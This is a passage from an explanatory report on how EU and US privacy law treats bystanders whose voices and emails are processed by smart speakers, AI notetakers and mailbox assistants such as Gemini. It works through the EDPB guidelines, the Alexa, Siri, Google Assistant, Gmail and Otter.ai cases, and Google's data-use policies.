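Both authorities were waiting for common guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) show how the GDPR's enforcers understood the law, though they don't rule on any case and a court could read the law differently.

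The Board divides the people whose data an assistant processes into registered users, non-registered users and accidental users. Suppose Ana visits Ben, who is the registered user of a smart speaker he set up in his kitchen. If Ana asks the speaker for a song, she is a non-registered user. If it mistakes part of her sentence for the wake phrase, she is an accidental user. The Board separately addresses cases where her voice is in the background while Ben asks for the weather, and advises designers to consider technology that removes background voices.

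These distinctions matter legally because of a second EU law, the e-Privacy Directive. A company needs consent to store information on somebody's device or read information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. In the Board's view, the rule covers a smart speaker that sends audio to a server. When Ana asks for a song, the company may process her voice to play it. But the Board says companies should process the data of non-registered users such as Ana only to carry out their requests. Taken literally, this keeps Ana's request out of human review and training even if Ben has opted in to both.

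When the speaker wakes by mistake, Ana has requested nothing. The Board considers it highly unlikely that an exception to the consent rule would apply or that an accidental activation could count as consent. It says a company that learns of such a recording should check whether it has a valid legal ground for each use and otherwise delete it. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Board takes the stricter position that a company that discovers an accidental recording during review should immediately delete it and all associated data, and not use them for any purpose. Under that rule, developers would have to rely on staged tests like that of Dubois and colleagues to teach the software not to wake by accident.

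The Board accepts that people have to correct and label some data before speech software can learn from it. But it does not accept that a company needs to review recordings to perform its contract with the user, because an assistant already works when the user first turns it on. It generally regards consent as the most suitable legal ground and says users should be able to accept or refuse human review separately from other uses.

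The Board says reviewers should receive only the data they strictly need, with direct identifiers replaced, and their contracts should forbid them to identify anyone. Such a ban would have made the work very difficult for the reviewers who told VRT NWS that they looked up names online to spell them correctly. The Board also acknowledges that speech is especially hard to anonymize, since both the voice and the words can reveal who is talking. If a user withdraws consent, the company must stop training on that user's recordings but need not delete a model it has already trained.

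A smart speaker that recognizes household members by voice may have to compare their voices with others in the room, so it may analyse a guest's voice as biometric data without the guest's knowledge. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommends that the speaker identify voices only when a user asks it to, for example before opening a bank account, rather than analysing every voice it hears.

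### A dinner guest's recording under the GDPR

Suppose the smart speaker activates by mistake while Ana is telling Ben about her diagnosis, and a human reviewer later hears ten seconds of the conversation.

Ben himself probably has no obligations to Ana under the GDPR. Its household exemption covers people who process personal data for purely personal or household activities, so he would not have to give his guests a privacy notice. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Czech homeowner could not rely on the exemption for a security camera that also filmed the public street.

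Ben's exemption does not cover the company that runs the assistant. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The company also processes recordings for its own purposes. The Board gives the example of a provider that uses recordings made for a bank's voice service to improve its own speech recognition. For that use, the provider is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for it. The assistant company is likewise the controller when it has people review what Ana said at Ben's table.

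The company therefore needs a legal ground. Ana has no contract with it for Ben's speaker and has not consented, so the most plausible ground is legitimate interests. The company has to pursue a lawful interest, and better speech recognition easily qualifies. It also has to show that the processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same result. This is harder to show, because it could use paid volunteers or consenting users' requests instead. Finally, Ana's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

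That balancing depends largely on what Ana could reasonably expect. She may know that Ben's speaker listens for a wake phrase, but she is unlikely to expect a stranger to hear her diagnosis. The Court of Justice considered a related argument in a 2023 judgment on Meta, which had combined its users' Facebook data with data about their activity elsewhere. The court doubted that "product improvement" could override the users' interests, given the scale of the processing and because they could not reasonably expect it. Those users had accounts with Meta, while a bystander like Ana may not have one with the speaker's maker. The Board likewise says in its voice guidelines that legitimate interests should not defeat a request for erasure, in particular because people do not reasonably expect further processing.

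Reasonable expectations resemble the norms in contextual integrity, since Ana's expectations come from the customs of dinner among friends and not from a privacy policy she has never seen. But if so many companies reviewed kitchen conversations that every guest came to expect it, a company could argue that Ana should have expected it too. Under contextual integrity, however, the practice would not become appropriate just because people had grown used to it.

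Ana's diagnosis may create a further obstacle. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, and although explicit consent is, the company does not have hers. Even if the company never set out to collect health information and could not know what the recording contained until somebody listened, that does not give it a reason to keep the recording once the reviewer has heard the word "diagnosis".

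The company must also tell people what it does with their data, and the rules depend on where it got the data. If it collects data from the person concerned, it must tell them at the time. European regulators count data from cameras and other sensors as collected from the person, so this rule probably covers the recording of Ana's voice. The Board says that companies should find a way to inform accidental users no later than when the processing takes place, and admits that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice". Ana can see from a light on the speaker that something is happening, but not that a person may listen later.

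If instead Ben tells the speaker to remind him that Ana starts treatment on the 14th, the company has obtained her data from someone else. It must then inform her within a reasonable period, normally a month at most. The GDPR waives this duty where informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, though the company must still protect the person's interests, for instance by publishing the information. The exception probably covers most people users mention, since the company has no address for Ana and would have to investigate who she is to write to her. The same rule and exception apply to people named in somebody else's email.

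In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations and will apply from April 2027. It addresses the delays Caspar complained about but does not change a company's obligations to guests.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would state expressly in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. The rules described above on household use, legitimate interests and information were still in force when the Commission published the proposal, which cannot change them unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Even under the proposal, a company would have to weigh its interests against Ana's and obtain consent where another law requires it. The right to object would be of little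 use to Ana as long as she did not know about the recording.

### The Alexa case in the United States

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR, and the federal case against Amazon over Alexa concerned children and broken promises. The Justice Department filed the complaint on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under a children's online privacy law and a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In May 2023, the FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $25 million penalty.

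The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC announces 25 million fine against Amazon for kids privacy violations* (2023). When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it allegedly removed the files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them. The FTC also accused Amazon of misleading users about the deletion of voice and location data and of unfair practices involving employees' access to data. The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine* reported that Amazon disagreed with the allegations. Amazon settled before any court ruled on them.

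The proposed court order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and barred it from using such data to train its algorithms. Amazon also had to tell customers how it kept and deleted voice and location data, according to the US Department of Justice. The training ban addressed the company's main reason for keeping the recordings. But the complaint dealt mostly with what Amazon had told its customers and their parents, so it would have had little bearing on a guest to whom Amazon had made no promises.

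### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

American customers sued Apple and Google in class actions, in which a few people represent a larger group. Both companies denied wrongdoing and then settled.

| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period covered | 17 September 2014 to 31 December 2024 | 18 May 2016 to 19 March 2026 |
| Who could claim | Current or former owners or purchasers of a Siri device whose private communications Apple obtained or shared after an unintended activation | Buyers of Google-made devices; also users and members of their households whose communications Google obtained through a false activation or disclosed to an outside review firm |
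| Payment | Up to $20 per device, for at most five devices | Estimated $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for the others |

MacTech's *A settlement has been reached with Apple in a class action lawsuit* (2025) gives the definition of the settlement class, and *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025) gives the payment terms. Apple also agreed to permanently delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining its opt-in setting.

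Sources give different dates for the judge's final approval. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported an order on 4 September, while *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* (2025), from the claimants' lawyers at Lowey Dannenberg, gives 16 October. An appeal in November delayed the payments but failed within two weeks. Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gave 23 January 2026 as the approximate payment date.

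The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms of Google's settlement. It states that the court has not decided whether Google did anything wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reported preliminary approval in March 2026, with a final hearing scheduled for 1 October. Google pays claimants only if the judge gives final approval and any appeals have ended.

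The payments estimated in Power 107's *Google to pay $68M to end Assistant recordings class action* are small partly because the lawyers may ask for a third of the fund and up to $1.6 million in expenses. If the judge grants all of it, less than $44 million will remain for payments and administrative costs. The formula for dividing the money favours buyers, who receive four points for each device, up to three devices. People who claim because Google recorded or disclosed their words receive one point. So the buyer of a single speaker gets four times as much as a flatmate whose conversation reached an outside reviewer, even if the speaker never recorded the buyer by mistake.

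### The French inquiry into Siri

In February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint with the Paris public prosecutor using Le Bonniec's evidence. According to Philippe Latombe's parliamentary question, *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, the complaint was against persons unknown for invasion of privacy and unlawful processing of data, among other things. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reported that the prosecutor's office said in October it had referred the case to France's cybercrime office. The referral began an investigation and was not a finding against Apple.

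Le Bonniec wants investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them, according to SC Media's *France opens probe into Apple's Siri data practices*. Apple replied that it had never sold Siri data or used it to create marketing profiles. Those denials do not address Le Bonniec's main complaint, that people listened to private conversations. The complaint also prepared the way for a class action in France, according to a Politico report quoted in Michael Tsai's *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*.

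### What a guest could obtain

A guest like Ana could not have claimed anything from the Hamburg procedure or the Irish inquiries. Hamburg's intervention did make a reviewer less likely to hear her, because it made Google's reviews in Europe opt-in.

Under the GDPR, Ana can ask a company for a copy of her data, demand its deletion and complain to an authority. The Board says people without accounts have these rights too. But a company that stores recordings under Ben's account has no simple way to find Ana's voice among them. It could ask her for a voice sample and search for a match, but it would then be collecting biometric data from someone who wants it to hold less data about her. In practice, she would do better to ask Ben to delete the recording from his history, though he may not be able to delete a copy that the company has already separated from his account for review.

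The Alexa settlement gave guests no money. When Amazon deleted a recording as required, it also deleted any visitor's voice in it. It is less clear whether the deletion requirement covered recordings of a visiting child without an Alexa profile, because Amazon could identify inactive child accounts but might not know that a child had spoken to someone else's speaker.

A guest who had never owned a Siri device could not claim money from Apple's settlement. If Ana owned an iPhone and Ben's HomePod recorded her, the wording of the class definition might have included her, but payments depended on accidental activations of the claimant's own devices. She may have gained more from Apple's promise to delete its older recordings, which included the voices of guests as well as owners.

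In the Google settlement, Ben's flatmate could claim without owning a device, because the agreement defines a household as people "sharing a common abode". That definition excludes a dinner guest like Ana. But the agreement also defines a user as any US resident whose Google account was linked to at least one device with the Assistant, and the privacy class does not expressly require that this device made the recording. If Ana lived in the United States and had an Android phone linked to her account, she could argue that being recorded by Ben's speaker put her in the class. She would have had to file a claim by 27 August 2026, under penalty of perjury, about a recording she probably didn't know existed. If she belonged to the class and did nothing, she would receive no money and, once the settlement became final, would lose her right to sue Google over the same claims.

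The French case has not yet benefited bystanders, but the law behind it may suit their situation better. France's criminal code makes it an offence to deliberately record a person's private words without their consent, regardless of who owns the device. Because false activations are accidental, a prosecution might depend more on what Apple knowingly did with the recordings afterwards.

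## Lawsuits by people who never signed up: Gmail scanning and AI meeting notes

Most people who could claim money in the smart-speaker settlements had bought a device or lived with someone who had. In two other American disputes, people sued over services they had never joined. One group had exchanged emails with Gmail users, and Google had scanned those messages for advertising. The other had spoken in online meetings where somebody else was using Otter.ai, a service that records conversations and writes notes.

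Both groups relied on wiretapping laws. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication unless one of the parties has agreed beforehand. Most states have the same one-party rule, while about a dozen require everyone's agreement, according to Littler's *AI Transcription and Note-Taking Technologies*. California, where both disputes went to court, requires everyone's agreement.

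### Google's argument about people who write to Gmail addresses

The first Gmail suit was filed in November 2010, and by 2013 seven had reached Judge Lucy Koh. The plaintiffs alleged that Google intercepted emails before they reached the mailbox and analysed the text to choose advertisements and build profiles of its users. They wanted to represent several groups, including US citizens without Gmail who had exchanged emails with a Gmail user. Koh noted in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2013) that people in this group had not accepted any of Google's agreements. Their emails were allegedly intercepted in the same way as those of Gmail users.

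Google (2013) asked Koh to dismiss the case, arguing that even outsiders had given implied consent, which a court infers from what people knew and did. ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn't Coincidental, Grandma* summarizes Google's reasoning that everyone who uses email understands that such interceptions are part of how email works. Google compared the sender to someone who writes to a business colleague and cannot be surprised when the colleague's assistant opens the letter.

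The comparison with a secretary fits a spam filter better than it fits advertising, because a secretary opens the post for the recipient. Few senders would expect the secretary to keep notes on their letters for a separate business.

Google also relied on an exception for equipment that a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Koh reasoned that the word "ordinary" had to exclude something, so the exception covered only interceptions that helped transmit messages or were incidental to transmitting them. The plaintiffs had alleged that Google could run Gmail without reading emails for advertising. Koh also cited a Senate report on the 1986 amendments to the Act, which said that providers might have to monitor messages to route them, and that this did "not involve humans listening in on voice conversations".

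She also rejected Google's argument that users and outsiders had consented. She reasoned that a Gmail user who had read Google's privacy policies would not necessarily have understood that Google intercepted emails to build profiles and target advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine's *What's in Your Privacy Policy* (2013) quotes her as saying that accepting Google's argument about outsiders "would eviscerate the rule against interception".

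The finding about users mattered to the outsiders because, under the one-party rule, valid consent from Gmail users would have defeated the federal claims of everyone who wrote to them. Ana's federal protection would thus have depended on how clearly Google had explained the scanning to Ben.

Koh did dismiss one of the California claims, which concerned the recording of "confidential" communications. She reasoned that people who send emails cannot reasonably expect them to stay confidential, since the recipient can easily pass them on. Her ruling on the other claims was provisional, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case may continue. Daily Journal's *Giving Google a Piece of Your Mind* quotes her careful wording, that she "cannot conclude that any party" had consented.

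### Why the correspondents could not sue as a class

In March 2014 Koh denied the plaintiffs' request to certify four classes, one of which consisted of all non-Gmail users who had sent emails to Gmail users. O'Loughlin (2014), in *Privacy Class Action Against Google Denied*, put the number of email users whose privacy was at stake in the hundreds of millions. A class seeking damages has to show that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from one member to the next. ZwillGen's *Court Denies Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* reports that none of the four classes met this requirement, because the question of consent differed among members.

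Koh still refused, as she had in 2013, to infer consent merely from somebody's use of email. But a particular person might have known about the scanning and kept emailing Gmail users anyway, and Google was entitled to try to prove it. According to Top Class Actions (2014), the evidence would have included Google's disclosures and news articles as well as its terms. Suppose Ana had read a newspaper story about advertisements in Gmail in 2011 and kept writing to Ben, while her brother had never heard of the practice. A jury might find that she had consented and he had not, and it would have to decide the same question for every other member of the class.

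Ana could still have sued alone. Littler gives the federal damages as the greater of $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, which is a lot of money for one person but not much to cover several years of litigation against Google.

The ruling makes sense as class-action procedure, but it means that press coverage of a practice makes it harder for the people affected to sue together, because the company can more easily argue that some of them knew about it. Even if Ana knew, her only choices were to stop emailing Ben or persuade him to change providers. In a 2024 case about Google's advertising auctions, another court also refused to certify a damages class because of implied consent, as Inside Class Actions' *Affirmative Defense of Consent Leads to 23(b)(3) Class Certification Denial* (2024) describes.

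### Matera and the end of scanning for advertisements

In 2015 Daniel Matera brought a new case against Google on behalf of people who, like him, had no Gmail account. Google had by then rewritten its terms to tell users that its systems analysed their emails. This strengthened its argument that users had consented, but did nothing to inform people outside Gmail. In *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), Judge Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California again let the claims proceed on their merits.

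In March 2017 Koh rejected the parties' first settlement, partly because the proposed notice did not clearly tell outsiders what Google had done with their emails. That June, Google announced that it would stop using the contents of Gmail to personalize advertisements. Koh approved a revised settlement in 2018, in which Google promised that for three years it would not scan emails for advertising. The lawyers received about $2.2 million, and the class members received no money.

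A class that asks only for a change in the defendant's conduct does not have to show that common questions predominate, so Matera's lawyers could avoid the requirement that the earlier Gmail plaintiffs had failed to meet. A change in conduct also suited correspondents, since Google could not easily stop scanning only for those who had objected. But Google's promise applied only to advertising, not to spam filtering or the training of AI models, and its three-year term has ended.

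A newer case, *Thele v. Google*, shows how hard it can be to bring a similar claim about AI. Users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. A California federal court dismissed their complaint in July 2026. As the lawyer Vivian Wen explains, the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, because they described what Gemini could do with their messages but did not identify any personal data it had actually used. The court also refused to consider an injunction, because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off. They have since amended their complaint.

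Ana can't turn off a feature in Ben's account, so that reason for refusing an injunction would not apply to her. But she would find it even harder than Ben to prove what Gemini had done with her email, because all the records are in his account or on Google's servers.

### The notetaker in the meeting

On 24 February 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, took part in a Zoom meeting in which someone else was using Otter's notetaker. His complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), filed that August, alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used his words to train its speech recognition and other models.

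The notetaker joins a call as an extra participant and sends the conversation to Otter as people speak. According to the complaint, if the host has no Otter account, the notetaker requests permission only from the host. If the host has an account and has linked it to the meeting software, the notetaker may join without requesting anyone's permission. Otter can email participants beforehand, but this setting is off by default. Only the host can stop the notetaker during the meeting, whereas Read.ai, a competitor, lets any participant stop the recording.

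According to Otter's privacy policy, as quoted in the complaint, the company trained its models on audio from which it said it had removed identifying details, and on transcripts that "may contain Personal Information". Otter asked for explicit permission before anyone reviewed a recording manually. A user could give that permission by rating a transcript's quality and ticking a box that let Otter and outside contractors use the conversation for training. One participant's tick could therefore send everyone's words to a reviewer. In the policy, Otter told account holders to make sure they had "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and others.

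Courts combined Brewer's case with three others from August and September 2025. None of the plaintiffs was an Otter customer, according to UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026). Two of them live in Illinois, whose biometric privacy law requires written permission before a company collects a voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a speaker's voice. Otter allegedly uses voiceprints to recognize people across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs also sued under the Wiretap Act, California's wiretapping law, and laws on computer hacking, privacy, and unfair competition. MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026) reports that they said in written arguments that Otter had repeatedly recorded job interviews and medical consultations.

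Otter mainly argued that it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, so it cannot be an outsider listening in. On this view, the person who invited the notetaker was responsible for asking the others for permission. Otter also denied that anyone had suffered an injury. In April 2026 it argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged disclosing anything private or sensitive in the meetings, according to MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026).

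Leaving permission to the host is practical, since the host knows who is coming and can ask them at the start. But the host may not know what to ask for. Someone who says "do you mind if I record this?" is asking about notes, and a colleague who agrees has probably not thought about training data. The host also can't promise anything about what Otter will do with the recording later.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee rejected most of Otter's arguments. She found the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and storage of private conversations, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports. The main claims under the Wiretap Act, California's wiretapping law and the Illinois biometric law survived. Lee dismissed the hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's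 *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs had failed to show they could reasonably expect privacy.

According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Lee ruled that the plaintiffs could proceed with their argument that Otter was an eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing models. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by saying Lee held that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. No one had yet tested the evidence, and Otter may still win.

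### Party, tool or eavesdropper

Google and Otter both handled conversations between other people. Wiretapping laws treat a company differently depending on its role in a conversation. It is a party if people are addressing it, such as when a customer calls its helpline. It is a tool if it only does something for one of the parties, like a tape recorder on a desk. If it takes the contents for itself, it may be an eavesdropper. The table simplifies the rules for a call between Ana and Ben, using California as an example of a state that requires everyone's consent.

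| Role of the company | One-party consent (federal law and most states) | All-party consent (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the conversation | It may record without asking the others | It may listen, but needs everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation |
| Ben's tool | Ben's consent is enough | Ben needs Ana's consent to record a confidential conversation |
| Eavesdropper | Ben's consent is normally enough, unless the purpose is a crime or another legal wrong | The company needs consent from both Ana and Ben |

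Under the one-party rule, Ben can usually agree to the notetaker for both of them. The Otter plaintiffs try to use the exception in the bottom row to preserve their federal claim, as Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains. A suit filed in July 2026 against Granola, another notetaking company, uses the same argument. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, the argument may fail because of how the federal appeals court for California interprets the exception. It is a stretch to say that a company recording meetings to improve its software has a criminal or wrongful purpose.

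In California, the outcome depends more on whether the company counts as its customer's tool or as an eavesdropper, and judges apply different tests. Some treat the company as an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others ask only whether it is capable of doing so. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a case in which the judge applied the second test. A woman ordering from Domino's thought she was speaking to an employee, but ConverseNow's AI system was taking her order. The judge let her claims proceed because ConverseNow allegedly used callers' data to improve its own services.

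A company that actually trains on its customers' conversations may count as an eavesdropper under either approach. A notetaker would have a much better claim to be a tool if its contract barred it from using recordings for anything except the customer's notes. So in California, a large part of these companies' exposure to bystander lawsuits comes from the feedback pipeline.

Companies have also won some of these cases, and the law on AI notetakers is far from settled. According to Holland & Knight (2026), an Illinois federal court in January 2026 dismissed a Wiretap Act claim against a dental company and its call provider, RingCentral, under the "ordinary course of business" exception that Koh had read narrowly. California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) reports that the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor won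 on the evidence.

### Where consent and context give different answers

In all of these cases the courts mostly considered whether a particular person had agreed, whereas the test under contextual integrity is whether the flow of information suited its setting. The two tests often lead to the same answer. Koh's distinction between delivering an email and mining it for advertising resembles Nissenbaum's distinction between roles, as does the distinction between a tool and an eavesdropper. Claims for invasion of privacy are even closer to contextual integrity, because they often depend on what a reasonable person would expect.

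The answers differ when Ana has legally consented to something that still breaks a confidence. If she had read about Gmail's scanning and kept writing to Ben, a jury could have counted that against her, but reading about it would not have changed the norms of friendship. Or suppose Ben announces at the start of a call that he is recording, and Ana stays on the line. In *Rojas v. HSBC*, a California appeals court ruled in 2023 that consent implied by the circumstances defeated claims about recorded calls, according to Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools*. But Ana's agreement to Ben having notes does not make it appropriate for a company to train on what she says about her illness.

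A court could reach that conclusion as well, by finding that she had consented only to the recording. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a pending suit that depends on this point. A caller to the restaurant chain Chipotle was told that the call would be recorded. She argues that this did not inform her about SoundHound, the AI company that answered the phone and allegedly kept her words to improve its models.

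Some flows of information also suit the setting even though nobody has consented to them. Suppose Ben is hard of hearing and reads live captions while Ana tells him about her treatment. If the captioning company could use the audio for its own purposes, a California judge who looks at that capability might consider the company an eavesdropper unless Ana had agreed. Most people would think the captions were proper, since they help Ben follow his friend, as long as the company did nothing else with her words.

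The one-party rule produces the widest gap between wiretapping law and the norms of friendship. In most states, Ben's agreement to a notetaker is enough under the wiretapping laws, even if Ana has told him something in confidence. In California, her agreement may be needed too, although the norms of friendship are the same there. The Granola case shows how little control a bystander may have in practice. Bleicher and Landis report that the software allegedly takes sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. On some subscription plans, Granola allegedly uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which a participant without an account cannot do.

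Both approaches take account of what people were talking about, but a lawsuit can require the bystander to reveal some of it. According to Clifford Chance, Lee ruled that plaintiffs who claim a conversation was confidential have to give some detail of its substance, and that calling it "private" or "sensitive" is not enough. That is reasonable, because many meetings are neither private nor sensitive. But it also means that Ana would have to tell a court something about her diagnosis to complain that a company had heard it.

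The most important difference for the mailbox assistants of 2026 may be timing. The Gmail plaintiffs alleged that Google intercepted emails in transit, and Koh distinguished this from using material that the recipient already had. Ben's assistant fetches Ana's email after it has arrived. A Wiretap Act claim would therefore face an obstacle that the Gmail plaintiffs avoided, even if a reviewer later read every word. Under contextual integrity, it makes no difference whether the provider copied her email before or after Ben received it.

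## Other people's emails in the review and training of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat

What happens to Ana's email in Ben's mailbox depends largely on the rules of the company whose assistant he connects. He might use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Mistral AI's Le Chat. Google, OpenAI and Mistral say they do not train their models directly on a connected mailbox. They differ in how they treat the summaries and quotations an assistant makes from it, and Ben can change how Ana's words are treated if he rates an answer.

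The companies revise these rules often, so each one below has a date. The rules apply to personal accounts unless stated otherwise.

### Google's promise of 2023 and its addendum

In October 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, users could already connect it to Gmail, Docs and Drive. Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI* promised that content from those services was "not seen by human reviewers". Google also said it did not use the content to train Bard's model or show advertisements in Bard. Under that promise, Ben's assistant could have told him about Ana's email without a human reviewer reading it.

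On 14 January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence in the United States, a feature that lets Gemini combine information from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. It is off by default. Google said in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) that it did not train "directly" on the inbox, but on "limited info", such as prompts and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data. The post describes a driver who asked Gemini for the family minivan's number plate, and Gemini found the number in a photo. Google said it wanted its systems to learn that they can look up a plate, not to learn the number.

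The promise of 2023 is still online. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), a post on a German technology blog, reports that Google added a note in brackets beneath it on 16 October 2026. According to the note, users can now connect Workspace, which includes Gmail, to other Google services. Google may then use the data for training, and the data "can also be subject to human review in limited circumstances".

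The note came late, because by April Google had already described human review of connected Gmail data on a help page for AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine. For about six months, one Google page ruled out human review while another described it. Someone who had read the promise in 2023 and connected Gmail in 2026 would hardly have noticed the distinction Google could draw in its defense, that the promise covered only Bard's connections and not the newer feature.

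### What Google means by not training directly on the inbox

According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* (version of 10 November 2026), Gemini may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails and files when it answers a question. Google trains its models on these, on the user's prompts and on Gemini's responses. If an email is brief or particularly relevant to the question, the summary "may just be the email or file".

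Ana's email meets both conditions. It is three lines long, and it is the most important thing Ben missed. Gemini would have to condense a long newsletter, dropping most of the writer's words, but a short note from a friend hardly needs condensing. So Google's exception covers much of what people write to each other about illness, money and family.

Google's promise not to train "directly" on the inbox still keeps most of Ben's correspondents out of the training data. If he has 20,000 emails and his questions draw on 100 of them in a month, Google does not train on the other 19,900. But his questions tend to draw on the emails that matter most to him, and once Gemini has fetched one of these, the promise gives little protection to the person who wrote it.

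Connecting Gmail also gives Gemini access to messages Ana sent years ago and to any that arrive later. Google uses connected data to create "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". These data can include contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and Google warns that they may touch on race, religion or health. If Gemini infers from several messages that Ana is a close friend who is seriously ill, that inference is derived data about her, even if she never wrote that.

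Google trains on this material only if the user has left on a setting called Keep Activity, which saves Gemini chats. Ben can't keep his mailbox connected and refuse training by turning the setting off, because Google stated in October 2026 that Gemini cannot connect to Workspace while it is off. He can still delete individual chats. In June 2026 Google said that deleting them prevents further use for product improvement unless reviewers have already seen them. Disconnecting Gmail does not remove what Gemini has copied into earlier chats.

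### What reviewers receive

Google has people, some of them from outside firms, review a subset of the connected data that Gemini processes, but it does not give the percentage. The June 2026 version of Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says reviewers may see the user's interactions with Gemini, as well as summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails and files. It repeats the caveat that a summary may be the whole email, so reviewers may see all of a short email like Ana's. They have less access to photographs like hers, because they see only summaries and inferences based on the user's photo library unless the user has submitted feedback or Google is dealing with abuse.

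Before outside reviewers receive the material, Google disconnects it from Ben's account and takes steps to "reduce" personal information in it, again with an exception for abuse or harm. Google does not expressly make the same commitment about its own employees. Some personal information may also remain, because Google commits only to reducing it. A filter can recognize a phone number by its format, but it is probably harder to detect that an illness and a treatment date identify Ana to somebody who knows her.

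Google says that in training it either reduces personal information or applies a technique such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's records can affect the result. Ana can't tell which of these, if either, would protect a particular sentence in her email, because Google presents them as alternatives.

Google may keep another person's email longer if the Gemini chat containing it is selected for review. It deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, but it may keep a reviewed chat for three years.

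An anonymous account on the software site GitHub made a stronger allegation in November 2026. According to *Der Nachtrag in Klammern*, the account claimed that Gemini searched the mailbox even when a question did not mention Gmail, and that the amount of text Gemini copied into the chat varied from nothing to an entire file. The account published no logs or screenshots and did not say how many tests it had run, so this is weak evidence. But Google's description allows for most of that range in the amount copied, because the user leaves Gemini to select the relevant emails and how much of them to use.

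### The same mailbox under different terms

Ben can also ask the version of Gemini built into Gmail about his week. As of October 2026, Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says that the company does not train generative models on the content this version uses and does not store the prompt or the answer without permission. The page also says that different terms apply once a user shares Workspace data with the Gemini app or with Search.

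Gemini can read Ana's email and give Ben roughly the same answer in Gmail and in the Gemini app. Her words may be used for training if he asks in the Gemini app, but not if he asks in Gmail. Ben may not know that where he asks affects how her words are used.

Her words would also have more protection if she wrote to his work account. Google says that, without permission, it does not have people review the content of work and school accounts or use it to train generative models outside the organization. Since Google already offers a mailbox assistant on these terms, it is harder to argue that it must train on private mail to offer one at all. Google could reply that what it learns from personal accounts improves its products for everyone.

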